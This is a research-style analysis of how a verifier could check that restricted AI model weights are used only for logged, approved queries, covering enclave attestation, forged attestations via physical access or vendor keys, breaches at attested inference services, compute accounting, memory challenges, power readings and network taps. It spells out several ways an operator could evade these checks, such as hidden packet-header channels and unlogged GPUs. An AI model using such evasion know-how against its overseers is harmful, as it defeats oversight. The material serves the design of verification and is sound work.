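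A verifier that has only the verdict cannot investigate further or repeat the check when better screening software appears. It is better off also holding salted hashes, which reveal nothing about the text but let it demand more information later. If there is a mismatch, the investigation the parties have agreed on can then reveal more at each step. In the invented case, they might first rerun the failed entry on different hardware, then open the entries around it, and only then let people from both sides read the text.

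### What each side fears

The operator fears that inspection is a cover for theft, because the verifier's equipment handles the weights and customers' text. Cankaya says there is practically no tolerance for leakage from the isolated computers to the verifier, since even a few bits could matter. He is less strict about secret signals to and from the operator's own servers, because a very slow channel could not support much hidden AI work. To limit theft, the operator gets a copy of everything the verifier's devices transmit and recomputes the hashes itself. It can also require that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

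A malicious verifier could use attestation to gather intelligence by collecting software measurements, lasting device identifiers and vendor details, as Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) describe in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*. None of the four levels of disclosure protects the trade secrets in the operator's serving software either, because even a verdict alone is weak evidence unless someone has read the program that produced it.

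The verifier's concern is that the records reveal too little. Cankaya argues that a verifier can learn little about whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose from totals, such as the computing power used to train the model or the share of computing that goes to training. Hashes identify individual pieces of work, but a verifier cannot tell 300,000 hashes of enzyme questions from 300,000 hashes of random text. The operator can add labels, but the verifier has to open samples to check that the labels are true.

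### Facts that no record contains

Even if the operator opened all 300,000 entries to the verifier, the records would not contain:

- **The purpose of the query.** A laboratory can sign a statement of purpose, but the record then shows only what it stated.
- **Who typed it.** A signature identifies the laboratory's key, which an employee may have shared or lost.
- **What happened to the answer.** The record ends when the answer leaves the enclave. Someone at the laboratory could use it for the stated project, send it to a fourth laboratory, or combine it with others to do something that the rule forbids.
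- **Whether the answer was right or safe to follow.** A correct model hash identifies the weights, and the same weights can give harmful answers.
- **Whether the operator deleted the text.** Tsyrulnikov's draft lists proof of deletion among the things it does not attempt.
- **Whether another copy of the weights exists.** Every exact copy has the same hash, so finding other copies, like finding unlogged runs, takes evidence from outside the log.

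### A private service under review

An attestation may also prove much less than the service's description suggests. Venice, which sells access to AI models, offers a service with encrypted prompts and attested hardware. A customer might take this to mean that a known program runs a known model and that nobody else can read the conversation. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar, who writes software that connects to the service, examined what the attestation covers.

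He found that the prompt leaves his computer encrypted and that an enclave run by Phala decrypts it. This enclave passes the text to a second attested machine, which sends it on to the GPUs. He could verify the chain as far as the second machine, but he also found several gaps:

- The first enclave builds its program each time it starts, so the attestation does not identify the exact code.
- Someone may be able to add a key that gives full remote access to the enclave, and the attestation does not show whether anyone has.
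- The approved settings allow error logs that could expose parts of failed requests.
- The system records whether the next machine passed its check, but does not stop if the check fails.
- The measurements do not cover the serving software or the model weights.

Bednar concludes that the attestation proves less than "private inference" suggests, but is still much better evidence than a provider's promise not to keep logs. That may be enough for a customer choosing where to send a prompt, but it would not be enough for restricted weights, because an operator with the same set-up could attach a valid attestation to all 300,000 entries without showing that the restricted model had answered any of them. According to Bednar, a report on Venice by Andrew Miller also found that attestation covers only parts of the system. Miller runs a public dashboard that tests about 20 such services every day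 and compares their claims with what their attestations prove.

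## How far can the records be trusted when the hardware operator is the party being checked?

Engineers built enclaves to protect customers from the companies that rent them computers. A hospital that keeps patient records on a rented server, for example, wants to know that the cloud provider's administrators, or a thief with their passwords, cannot read those records. In the usual arrangement, as Gloria Z describes it, the hospital supplies the software, the provider supplies the machine, and the hospital uses the hardware to confirm that its program is running unaltered. The provider has little interest in one hospital's data and would lose a lot of business if caught taking servers apart.

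When the weights are restricted, the party being checked also has physical control of the machine. The operator owns the building, employs the guards and technicians, and benefits if the record is false. In the invented case, it has sole access to the eight machines for all 720 hours of the month, and the verifier sees only what arrives over the network.

The vendors' division of roles assumes a more cooperative operator than one under inspection may be. NVIDIA does not trust the platform operator with the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory, but does trust it to start the virtual machine correctly and keep it available. The operator can still switch off the power, block the network or refuse to start the approved software. For a hospital, this would mean an outage, but an operator under inspection could do it deliberately to lose the latest log entries.

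### What the chip makers say about physical access

Research published since 2025 has shown that someone with physical access to a server can obtain the keys that sign its attestations and use them to forge attestations that pass the standard checks. The vendors accept the findings but say they never promised to prevent such attacks.

In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said that the research does not change its earlier "out of scope statement" on physical attacks. On the same day, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fixes because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". AMD responded similarly to a different group of researchers in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. NVIDIA also lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things its confidential virtual machines do not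 protect against.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another problem that requires physical access. AMD again places it outside the threat model, but this time it issued fixes as an extra layer of defence. It released them between November 2025 and April 2026 and published the notice in August. Such delays are normal because they give customers time to update, but during those months a verifier who relied on public notices could not know why it should insist on the newest firmware.

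People who write about enclaves sometimes claim more for them than the manufacturers do. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a guide to securing AI systems, repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The manufacturers' own documents contradict this. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) criticizes the manufacturers' position because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His objection is reasonable given what buyers expect, but a verifier has to go by what the manufacturers promise, and none of the three promises that its attestations will hold against someone who has the machine.

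Flaws in an enclave are usually fixed with a firmware update, after which verifiers reject reports from older versions. A developer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on enclaves, writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that an update does not work here because the weakness lasts as long as the hardware does. An agreement that relied on today's processors would therefore have to protect the machines physically or wait for new processors.

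A forged attestation would do the most harm at the key service. The service would send the decryption key to an ordinary computer misidentified as an approved enclave, giving the operator a readable copy of the restricted weights that nobody could take back. The operator could also attest a signing key that it held and sign false receipts with it. It still could not forge the laboratories' signatures on their queries or change entries under a root that the verifier already held, and an invented answer would still fail a rerun.

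### Where the machine is

An attestation shows that a genuine chip started a particular program, but not where the chip is or who can open the case. The Ritual developer treats custody as a separate assurance, which chip makers do not supply, and gives an example from Google's cloud. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel server can run it at home and get an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

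Intel has designed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If someone resets the processor to its factory state, its identifier changes and the old statement no longer applies. The tools for this had not shipped when the Ritual developer wrote. Once they ship, they should help the hospital know that its server is in a building guarded by Google employees.

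For restricted weights, the same signature would only confirm that the party being checked has the machine. The signature would be useful if someone else ran the site. A company that rents its 64 GPUs from a large cloud provider and never enters the building is much easier to check than one that keeps them in its own basement, even if both run identical software. In the rented case, the verifier has to trust the cloud provider, but may find that acceptable when checking an ordinary company.

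### Whoever holds the root keys

An operator can forge attestations without tampering with its hardware if the vendor helps. The verifier accepts an attestation because a chain of certificates leads back to the vendor's root key. Anyone who controls that key can certify a new attestation key that has never been inside a chip and use it to sign any measurement. The forged attestation would pass every step of the verifier's check, and an inspector who took the operator's machines apart would find nothing wrong.

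The vendor also decides which versions count as current. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how, after a flaw, Intel starts a recovery process by adding newly signed components to the trusted set. Everyone concerned must then install them. A verifier has to ask Intel whether an attestation comes from a sound version.

Chip vendors are subject to government pressure. The Ritual developer points to national security letters, which American agencies use to demand records while forbidding the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The developer argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root material for their processors and that such a letter could force them to hand over keys, but admits that this part is speculative. The letters probably could not be used this way, because by law they cover only certain kinds of business records.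 But a government has other ways to put pressure on a chip maker, and it would want to keep those secret too.

In an agreement between states, the value of an attestation depends on who is checking whom. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. If China were checking an American operator, the vendor would be under the authority of the operator's own government, and a Chinese verifier would have little reason to trust an attestation more than the American government's word. If the United States were checking a Chinese operator that used American chips, the verifier could trust the vendor but would have to worry about what the operator did to the machines. The operator might also suspect that the chips sent information to the United States. Switching to Chinese chips would address that suspicion, but the American verifier would then have little reason to trust the vendor.

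Amazon is both the vendor and the host of Nitro Enclaves. Only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation, and the Ritual developer notes that Nitro does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Nitro was also the only platform on which Tsyrulnikov's demonstration could check a receipt back to the enclave's key. Those receipts would be good evidence about a company that rents from Amazon, but if Amazon were the operator under inspection, they would be Amazon's own signed statements about itself.

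### What went wrong at two attested services

Ordinary software flaws and a server in the wrong mode caused the failures reported at attested services in November 2026, and none involved forged attestations.

NEAR AI sells inference inside enclaves. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program the company uses to serve models, and ran code inside one inference server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched the requests the server was processing, including confidential ones. The intruder also downloaded the account details of about 100 users from an internal system, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the enclaves.

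NEAR AI says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software inside the enclave. Nothing in its report suggests that the hardware's isolation failed. The intruder got in through a program that the attestation covered and that customers had good reason to accept. In the invented case, an intruder in the same position might query the restricted model without passing the approval check or leaving a receipt, and the start-up measurement would not change.

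Phala also runs its models in enclaves, but Andrew Miller, who runs the public dashboard of such services, reports that its breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. He adds that the intruder also had to break into a monitoring system outside the enclave. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) judges that a properly used enclave should have stopped the attack. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that Phala's customer traffic passed through software in a development mode.

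A test by the security company Dragos exposed the Phala breach. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), Dragos planted secrets in about two million prompts between July and November and watched for anyone who used them. It found that attackers had been taking data from three AI providers, in one case since mid-July, and that none of the three knew. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it dropped three of them and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 services. It does not name the three, but Miller says Phala was apparently one. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after 11 November.

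Phala had a different problem in June. The company says an attacker could change the start-up script of other customers' virtual machines and copy their secrets. It says the problem did not affect the attestation chain or machines that used its alternative key service, which takes its rules from a public blockchain. If that is right, the damage depended on who could change the rules for releasing keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had warned of this risk in cloud key services.

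### Why the reviewers missed the flaws

Both companies build on open-source software, so outsiders could read the code, and volunteers did. teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, has reviewed all of the dozens of software images that NEAR AI has released since July. In August it noted that some administrative functions in SGLang needed no password, and in September that only one NEAR AI program restricted outside access to them. It missed a flaw in that program and didn't notice that one of the functions could run code. The intruder used both. teemoon acknowledges on its page about the incident that its reviews missed these steps.

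Miller also describes a weakness in the encryption Venice uses that could let someone inside Venice read customers' answers. Four volunteer reviews had covered the same code since March without reporting it. One was by Miller and two were by Bednar, whose study of Venice's attestation found several other gaps. Four reviews give much less assurance than their number suggests if the reviewers all ask the same questions. A reviewer comparing measurements with source code may never consider what an insider could do to the unencrypted parts of a message.

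Money is part of the explanation. Apart from a 2025 audit of dstack, which both companies' services run on, no professional firm has audited this software, according to Miller, who also knows of no private inference provider that rewards people for finding flaws in it. A treaty body could pay for better reviews, but it could not count on the operator's help.

### Guarded sites and sealed cases

To guard against the operator opening the machines, the verifier can try to prevent it or make sure that it leaves traces. Large cloud companies already protect their buildings well. The Ritual developer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical control at Google's data centres, and argues that a physical attack there would involve many people, any of whom might talk. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, thinks it is a mistake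 to try to remove all need to trust the host, because "No security layer has ever been bulletproof." Glaze sees confidential computing as a way to make it too expensive for anyone to force a company to disclose customers' data, and thinks one whistleblower could ruin a company that stole it.

Most of these protections fail when the operator is the suspect, because its guards will let its own technicians in. The site would need guards who answer to both sides or to a third party. Harack, Trager and colleagues' plan for a jointly verified data centre is a step towards this, but the data centre is meant for confidential checks and would not house the whole cluster.

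Tamper-evident cases cost less. Inspectors put each machine in a case with a seal that nobody can open and restore without leaving a mark, as nuclear inspectors have long done with containers and cameras. With eight machines, an inspector could check every seal at each visit. If visits are monthly, though, a broken seal may go undiscovered for up to 30 days. Exposing a falsified log is still useful after 30 days, but by then a stolen copy of the weights could be anywhere. To protect the weights, the case has to respond as soon as someone opens it, for example by erasing the keys, without being triggered by a failed fan or vibration from a passing lorry.

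Sealed cases also make repairs harder. GPUs fail often enough that technicians at a large site replace some every week, and each replacement requires breaking a seal with an inspector present. This is a nuisance with 64 GPUs, but 100,000 GPUs require a resident staff of inspectors, and the operator may suspect that they came to steal.

### Chips that both sides can inspect

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using enclaves to check AI agreements is that the hardware is hard to audit. Outsiders can read published source code and rebuild the program from it, but they cannot do the same with a processor whose design is a trade secret.

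Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal for hardware that could enforce rules on its own operator, developed by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others in 2024 and 2025. Each AI chip would have a second, much simpler processor beside it, which would see the data going in and out and enforce rules the parties had agreed on. A physical enclosure around both would detect tampering and disable the chip. The design would be open so that rival states could study it, and changing the rules would require the consent of more than one party. The second processor could refuse to load restricted weights without an approved program, and could keep its own count of the work done.

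Even if a chip's design is open, the factory may not have built what the design shows. Specialists can strip a chip layer by layer and compare it with the drawings, but this destroys the chip. If the manufacturer had put a hidden function in every chip, the verifier could find it by taking apart a few chosen at random. If the operator had replaced just one of the 64 chips, destroying eight at random would have only a one in eight chance of finding it. The second processor can be small and use older manufacturing methods, which makes it easier to check than a modern GPU with tens of billions of transistors.

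These chips do not yet exist in quantity, and Gloria Z notes that FlexHEG is one of several hardware proposals with long lead times. The enclosure would also have to withstand attacks by a state laboratory that could practise on as many copies as it wanted.

Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand will solve many of these problems, because customers of private AI services want much the same things as inspectors. That seems right for large models and complicated software, but more doubtful for physical attacks, since most commercial customers are content to trust a cloud company to keep its buildings secure.

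Gloria Z also considers a more drastic idea, a chip with the weights built into its circuits, which could run no other model. A manufacturer could make one in theory, but each model would need a specially produced chip, which would be useless once the model changed. The chip would also run unapproved queries, so the approval check would still need protection.

### Each side brings its own computer

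The parties don't need a chip they all trust if they check sampled log entries in an evaluation environment. In Cankaya's isolated room, for example, the operator, the verifier and a third party each have their own computers, and a result leaves only if all three agree.

A result comes out only if the operator's computer and the verifier's computer both produce it. If the operator's computer wrongly reports that entry 115,200 passed, the verifier's computer reports a failure, and the result is blocked. If the verifier's computer outputs a piece of the weights disguised as a result, the operator's computer produces no match, so the output is blocked too. One computer alone can therefore block a result but cannot change it. A false pass would require the verifier's own computer to report it too, so the verifier has to worry mainly about its own supplier.

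This makes it important that the parties can use different chips. If all three sets came from one American company, a hidden function in its processors could corrupt them all. Cankaya's program imitates the rounding of NVIDIA's GPUs on ordinary processors, which should let a Chinese verifier rerun an answer on processors it chooses and still compare every bit.

The Ritual developer notes that when several parties run the same calculation, each added party makes the result more reliable, because one honest party is enough to expose a wrong result. But each party that holds a secret is another place from which it can leak. This is a drawback of Cankaya's room, where three sets of computers hold the restricted weights and the laboratories' queries. The walls, the power supply and the single outgoing wire have to contain all three, and the verifier's computers can probably never leave the room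 in working order.

The room cannot make up for a log that omits queries, so the hashes the computers check against should come from something the operator cannot write to, such as devices on the network cables.

### What nuclear inspectors tried

Brookhaven National Laboratory developed CIVET, the warhead-checking system Cankaya cites, which gives a "go" or "no go" result. Sandia National Laboratories developed a similar system called TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System. Both compare the radiation from an object with a stored template from a known warhead.

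The host and the inspector both have to trust the machine, and each wants to be the last to handle it before the measurement. The host fears that the inspector has fitted a transmitter, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the machine to show a match for anything. The usual suggestion is to build several identical copies and choose among them at random. With ten copies, the inspector might take three home to dismantle and use one of the others. A host who had rigged all ten would certainly be found out, while a host who had rigged one would have a 10% chance of seeing it used and a 30% chance of having it taken apart. The same procedure would suit the computers in an evaluation environment, as long as the inspectors take their copies away before any of the computers handles secret information.

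Comparing an item with a warhead template proves nothing unless the template came from a real warhead, just as a hash check proves little unless the hash belongs to the restricted model. In both cases, someone other than the party being checked needs to vouch for the original.

The simplicity of CIVET and TRIS is harder to copy. They handled little data, so their computers could be basic enough to inspect. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser went further in 2019 and built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975. They reasoned that nobody designing it then would have thought to hide a back door for warhead inspections. A processor like that does several thousand multiplications a second, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about five months to produce one token. The simple, inspectable device can therefore only compare the three results and release one,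 while the reruns have to happen on modern chips that no one can fully inspect.

### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

Every measure so far is imperfect, but the verifier may not need a perfect one. An operator who has to stay hidden should refrain from cheating once the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Several weak checks can add up to a fairly large chance of detection. Suppose sampled reruns, seal inspections and staff interviews each have a 30% chance of exposing a scheme. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 66% (1 − 0.7³). The operator also has to guess at checks it cannot see, such as a foreign intelligence service's sources.

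This argument applies fairly well to physical attacks, because technicians have to carry them out, managers have to approve them, and any of these people may later talk. It applies poorly to a secret order to a vendor, since a handful of people could arrange a false certificate and leave nothing at the site for an inspector to find. The Ritual developer similarly contrasts attacks on hardware, which are hard to keep quiet, with legal demands, which customers may never hear about.

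The three checks may also fail together. A government that can order the technicians to break a seal can also order them to lie in interviews. The calculation also holds only if the operator cares about staying hidden, and it stops caring once it has what it wanted. If one month of unrestricted use of the weights were enough to finish a weapon or build a stronger model, discovery in the second month would come too late. In that case the checks would have to be quick as well as likely to succeed, and monthly inspections of the seals would be too slow.

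### Telling a fault from cheating

Another weakness in the argument is that deterrence requires a penalty, and the verifier can hardly demand a severe one until it knows that a failed check was not an accident.

Suppose one honest entry in 10,000 fails its rerun because of a memory error or a wrong version number in the log. If the verifier checks 300 entries a month in the invented case, an honest operator has about a 3% chance of at least one failure. An operator that also hides 30 false entries among the 300,000 has about a 6% chance. A verifier that initially put the chance of cheating at 5% should raise its estimate to only about 9% after a month with a failure, which justifies looking further but is far from enough for an accusation.

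The verifier can investigate a failed entry by rerunning it on different hardware. If the entry passes there, the checking computer was at fault. If it fails again, the verifier can look at how much of the answer differs, because a brief memory error may change one word, while an answer from another model will differ in many places. The verifier could also rerun the whole month, and should find about 30 failures from the honest operator and 60 from the cheat, a difference too large for chance. With 64 busy GPUs, that would take the equivalent of 13 to 21 GPUs for a month. An honest operator would trigger a full rerun about once every three years, so it might be practical.

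An operator that plans to cheat can prepare for this by tolerating errors from the start. If it lets its ordinary error rate rise to one in 1,000, it will have about 300 innocent failures a month, and 30 more will be hard to notice. The parties can respond by setting a limit on failures and a fixed penalty for exceeding it, whatever the cause. Nobody then has to prove intent, and honest operators have a reason to buy better hardware. But if the limit is 30 failures a month, an operator with excellent machines can use all 30 for cheating.

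Phala's server was in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave, even after someone had reported similar problems. Nothing suggests that this was more than carelessness. But if the same thing happened on a machine with restricted weights, the operator could also blame carelessness, and a verifier could not easily disprove it. An agreement would do better to count every hour in such a mode as an hour of unrecorded use and fix the consequences in advance.

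### Careless companies, cheating companies and states

The same signed log can be strong evidence about one operator and almost worthless about another.

| Operator | What is most likely to spoil the log | What an enclave-signed log is worth | What the verifier should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless company | A server in the wrong mode, old firmware, an intruder nobody noticed | Good evidence, if the verifier rejects debug modes and outdated versions | Professional audits, frequent fresh attestations, a few hundred reruns a month |
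| Cheating company | A flaw left open on purpose, or tampering with its own machines | Fairly good evidence on machines rented from an independent host, weak on its own | Outside hosting or seals, staff interviews, surprise inspections |
| State | Extracted keys, a false certificate from a vendor under its control, staff who follow orders | Little more than the state's own signed statement | An evaluation environment with each side's own computers, and evidence from outside the log |

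The enclave removes most of a careless company's temptation to mishandle the records and many of its chances to corrupt them by accident. The November incidents suggest that software flaws and neglected settings are the main danger, and better review would reduce both.

A company that wanted to attack its own hardware would need people with rare skills whom it could trust, and most vendors would have no reason to help. But a determined company could still extract keys from the hardware, so a verifier shouldn't accept attestations from machines in the company's own building unless those machines have some physical protection.

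If the operator is a state, the signature on the log adds very little assurance, because the state may have both the machines and influence over whoever certified them. Checks that do not depend on the enclave are still useful, such as reruns on the verifier's own computers and signatures from laboratories in other countries. The laboratories need to be in other countries because a government could tell its own to sign anything.

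A verifier may not know which of the three it is dealing with. A company that has kept honest logs for two years can start working for its government overnight if the government takes an interest in the restricted model, and its attestations would look the same. Rival states would therefore have to plan for the last row of the table even when the operator is an ordinary business, while a model owner checking a commercial licence can usually plan for only the first two.

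## How could a verifier find use that never entered the log?

A verifier needs evidence from outside the log to find queries that never reached the logging software. An enclave can pass attestation and log every query it receives while someone runs the same restricted weights on other queries in a second virtual machine on the same computer, on GPUs in the next room, or from a copy in another country.

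Even a small gap in the records matters at a large site. Suppose an operator with 10,000 GPUs leaves out 1% of them. At 10^15 operations a second each, the speed that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) assumes for an H100, those 100 GPUs would perform 10^24 operations in 116 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above that size. Running a finished model takes far less computation. If each GPU generated 50 tokens a second, the same 100 GPUs could write 216,000 answers of 2,000 tokens every day.

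### Accounting for the GPUs' time

Compute accounting compares an operator's declared work with the most its chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which the operator adds up all the declared computing that the verifier has checked, then shows that too little capacity is left over for a violation.

For the invented case, assume again that each GPU generates 50 tokens a second and that an average answer has 2,000 tokens. The 64 GPUs could then generate about 276 million tokens a day, but the 10,000 logged answers contain only 20 million, or about 7% of the cluster's capacity. The remaining capacity may be idle, but it is enough for another 128,000 answers a day, and the verifier can't tell from the log whether it was used.

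The simplest remedy is to run the restricted model on fewer GPUs.

| GPUs allotted to the restricted model | Share of capacity the log explains | Unlogged answers that would fit in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7% | 128,000 |
| 16 | 29% | 24,600 |
| 8 | 58% | 7,300 |
| 5 | 93% | 800 |

Five GPUs may be too few to hold the model, and the laboratories probably send most of their queries during working hours. If all 10,000 arrived within eight hours, answering them without a queue would take 14 GPUs. One machine with eight GPUs would be enough if the laboratories could wait overnight for some answers.

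The speed of 50 tokens a second is only an assumption, and the real speed depends heavily on the model and on how many queries the server handles together. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens a second for GPUs of the H100's generation. At that speed the log would account for less than 0.2% of the cluster's capacity, and a single GPU could generate all the logged answers in about three hours. The operator has a reason to understate the speed, because the log would then appear to account for more of the capacity, so the verifier has to measure the speed itself. Exact replay could help, since it can often confirm how many queries the server handled at each step. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable use of a cluster as an unsolved research problem.

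The declared work can also differ from the work the chips did. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that the operator honestly describes as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. An operator can also lie about the type of work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims to spend 80% of its computing on inference while the whole facility trains a model. The total amount of computing is weak evidence of how the chips were used unless the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work.

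Accounting also works only against large-scale use. At the assumed speed, 30 forbidden answers of 2,000 tokens each would occupy one GPU for 20 minutes, too little for any plausible accounting to detect over a month.

### Showing that a machine is idle

If the restricted model needs one machine, the operator could switch off the other seven and let inspectors seal them. An operator who wants them on standby could instead accept memory challenges, which are questions that a machine can answer in time only if it holds certain data in memory. The verifier fills each GPU's memory with random data, which nobody can compress, and at unpredictable moments asks for a hash that depends on that data and a fresh random number. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, the answer comes late.

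A verifier could look for hidden use by filling a GPU's memory with random data and timing its answers to challenges that require that data. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, filling 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes and sending 550 challenges. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead of the GPU's own. The delay also appeared when they ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the GPU, because some of the random data no longer fitted. They waited a random time of up to two minutes between challenges, so a GPU would face about 60 an hour. The challenges hardly affected its speed or power use, but the filled memory was unavailable for anything else.

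In the hypothetical case, seven idle machines have 56 GPUs. If each GPU had 20 gigabytes free, together they could hold 1.1 terabytes. That is too little for a two-terabyte model but enough for a one-terabyte model, so a verifier should fill more of the memory.

Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the test gives a wrong result or set a threshold for failing it. Their test also accepts an answer from another GPU of the same type. A dishonest operator could keep the random data on spare H100s in a nearby building, since sending the answer over a network adds only a few milliseconds. Finer timing might expose this. Cankaya estimates that a machine reads its own main memory in 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another machine over a fast network takes one or two microseconds. A device next to the machine might detect the difference, but he knows of no demonstration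 that one can tell one server's memory from another's. The verifier could prevent outside help by disconnecting the machine from all others during the test.

The weights could also be stored on the machine's disks and loaded again later. Cankaya therefore suggests overwriting all memory and storage with random data and checking samples of it. He expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of machines and hours for the disks. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments, which he describes as early work.

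### Power and network readings

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable should show roughly how much work a machine has done, and the operator's software cannot alter the meter. Baker and colleagues proposed using such sensors to check that declared work adds up to the expected total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) then measured how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss on Nvidia's A100 GPUs. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format, so the same reading could come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

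They found that a verifier who knows the declared number format could miss hidden work equal to between 0.41 and 1.16 of a machine's capacity. The lower figure comes from real pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same energy. The upper figure is a calculation that assumes every unknown favours the cheat. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than declared work.

More checks and assumptions reduce the upper figure to 0.059. The verifier reruns the declared work to learn how much energy it uses, assumes that the hidden work resembles real language-model calculations, and rules out power levels that only an unused GPU would have. The rerun helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no method ready for use lets an outsider verify that speed. Otherwise, the figure stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues used the chip's own energy counter instead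 of an outside meter and did not extend the result to a whole site.

Their formula also applies to a GPU that the operator declares idle. Idle A100s drew between 63 and 96 watts in their tests. With an allowance for meter error, this leaves room for hidden language-model work worth about 5% of the GPU's capacity. For the 56 idle GPUs in the invented case, that would be nearly three GPUs' worth, or about 6,000 answers a day. No work can be hidden on a machine that is switched off, which is a good reason to prefer that to leaving it idle.

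Some researchers try to recognise the kind of work instead of its amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using power and network readings have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That figure applies to cooperative cloud services, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. The classifiers might help to enforce a ban on training, but they can't reliably tell approved queries from forbidden ones, because both can put exactly the same load on the same GPUs.

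The volume of outgoing traffic is better evidence of weight theft than of unlogged use. The hypothetical cluster's answers total about 80 megabytes of text a day. If the outgoing link could carry only ten times that, sending out a two-terabyte model would take nearly seven years. Gloria Z points to such limits as a protection that still works when someone breaks the security rules.

### Hashing everything that leaves the building

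An unlogged answer is usually of little use until it reaches someone, so the cables are a good place to look for it. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the device on the cable hashes all traffic, whichever program produced it. So an operator who runs the restricted weights without the logging software still has to send the answers past that device.

An operator could hide messages in packet headers, so hashing the contents of the traffic is not enough. For example, the sender can choose each connection's port number. Choosing between 5000 and 5001 sends one hidden bit, which at 1,000 connections a second adds up to about ten megabytes a day. The device therefore overwrites such fields with random numbers. So that neither side can choose these numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two. The device also holds packets back and releases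 them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.

So far Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated this in software, at about 39 megabits a second. Other groups have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange already uses dozens of network taps to record trading traffic. Nobody has yet combined these parts into a device that two rivals could both rely on. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

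Speed and storage would not be obstacles for the invented cluster. Even if it sent each token separately with about 200 bytes of formatting, as chat services often do, a month's answers would take up about 120 gigabytes, or less than 0.4 megabits a second on average.

### One request, from the cable to the challenge

Entry 115,200 in the invented log is the enzyme question that a laboratory asked on day 12. With a tap on the cable, it would go through these steps:

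1. The device hashes the question's packets along with all the other traffic. If only the enclave can decrypt the question, the enclave has to save the key for a later check.
2. The model writes 500 tokens, which leave in 500 packets. If each hash covers 100 packets, the answer is spread over five or six hashes, some of which may also cover other traffic.
3. The hashes go to the verifier, with a copy to the operator, and both sides note when they arrive.
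4. The operator stores the packets and writes an index showing which hashes belong to this answer. The enclave adds its signed receipt to the log as usual.
5. Six months later, the verifier draws hashes at random, and one of them covers part of this answer. The request enters the evaluation environment through a link that carries data only inwards.
6. The operator supplies the packets, the index entries and the details needed for a rerun. The environment runs its usual checks and releases the hash if the answer passes.

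Cankaya's design doesn't depend on an enclave or its receipts. To test whether an attested log is complete, the environment's computers would also have to look up the receipt for each answer in step 6. The verifier draws from all the traffic, not from the log, so an answer left out of the log can still be drawn. If the operator had run the enzyme question without logging it and the verifier drew the answer, the computers would find no receipt for it.

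The number of hashes the verifier must open depends on how the operator sends its answers. Suppose the operator sends 500 unlogged answers in a month, packed into one file of about four megabytes. About 27 hashes would cover the file. If the 300,000 logged answers go out one token at a time, they take six million hashes, and the verifier would have to open about a tenth of them for a 95% chance of finding part of the file. If the enclave sends each answer in one piece, the logged answers take only about 18,000 hashes, and opening fewer than 2,000 would give the same chance. The verifier could also use the operator's index to open every file transfer and check only a sample of the answers.

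The tap cannot detect results that never cross the cable. Someone inside the building could read an answer on a screen and walk out, or the operator could send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks holding such hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit would make stealing a large model very slow, but one kilobit a second is still almost 11 megabytes a day, enough for about 1,300 answers of 2,000 tokens. The tap therefore has to be combined with compute accounting, which limits how many unlogged answers the operator can produce. The design by Cankaya and colleagues also does not limit hidden incoming messages, so an approved customer could hide a forbidden question inside a permitted one.

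### Inspections and chip tracking

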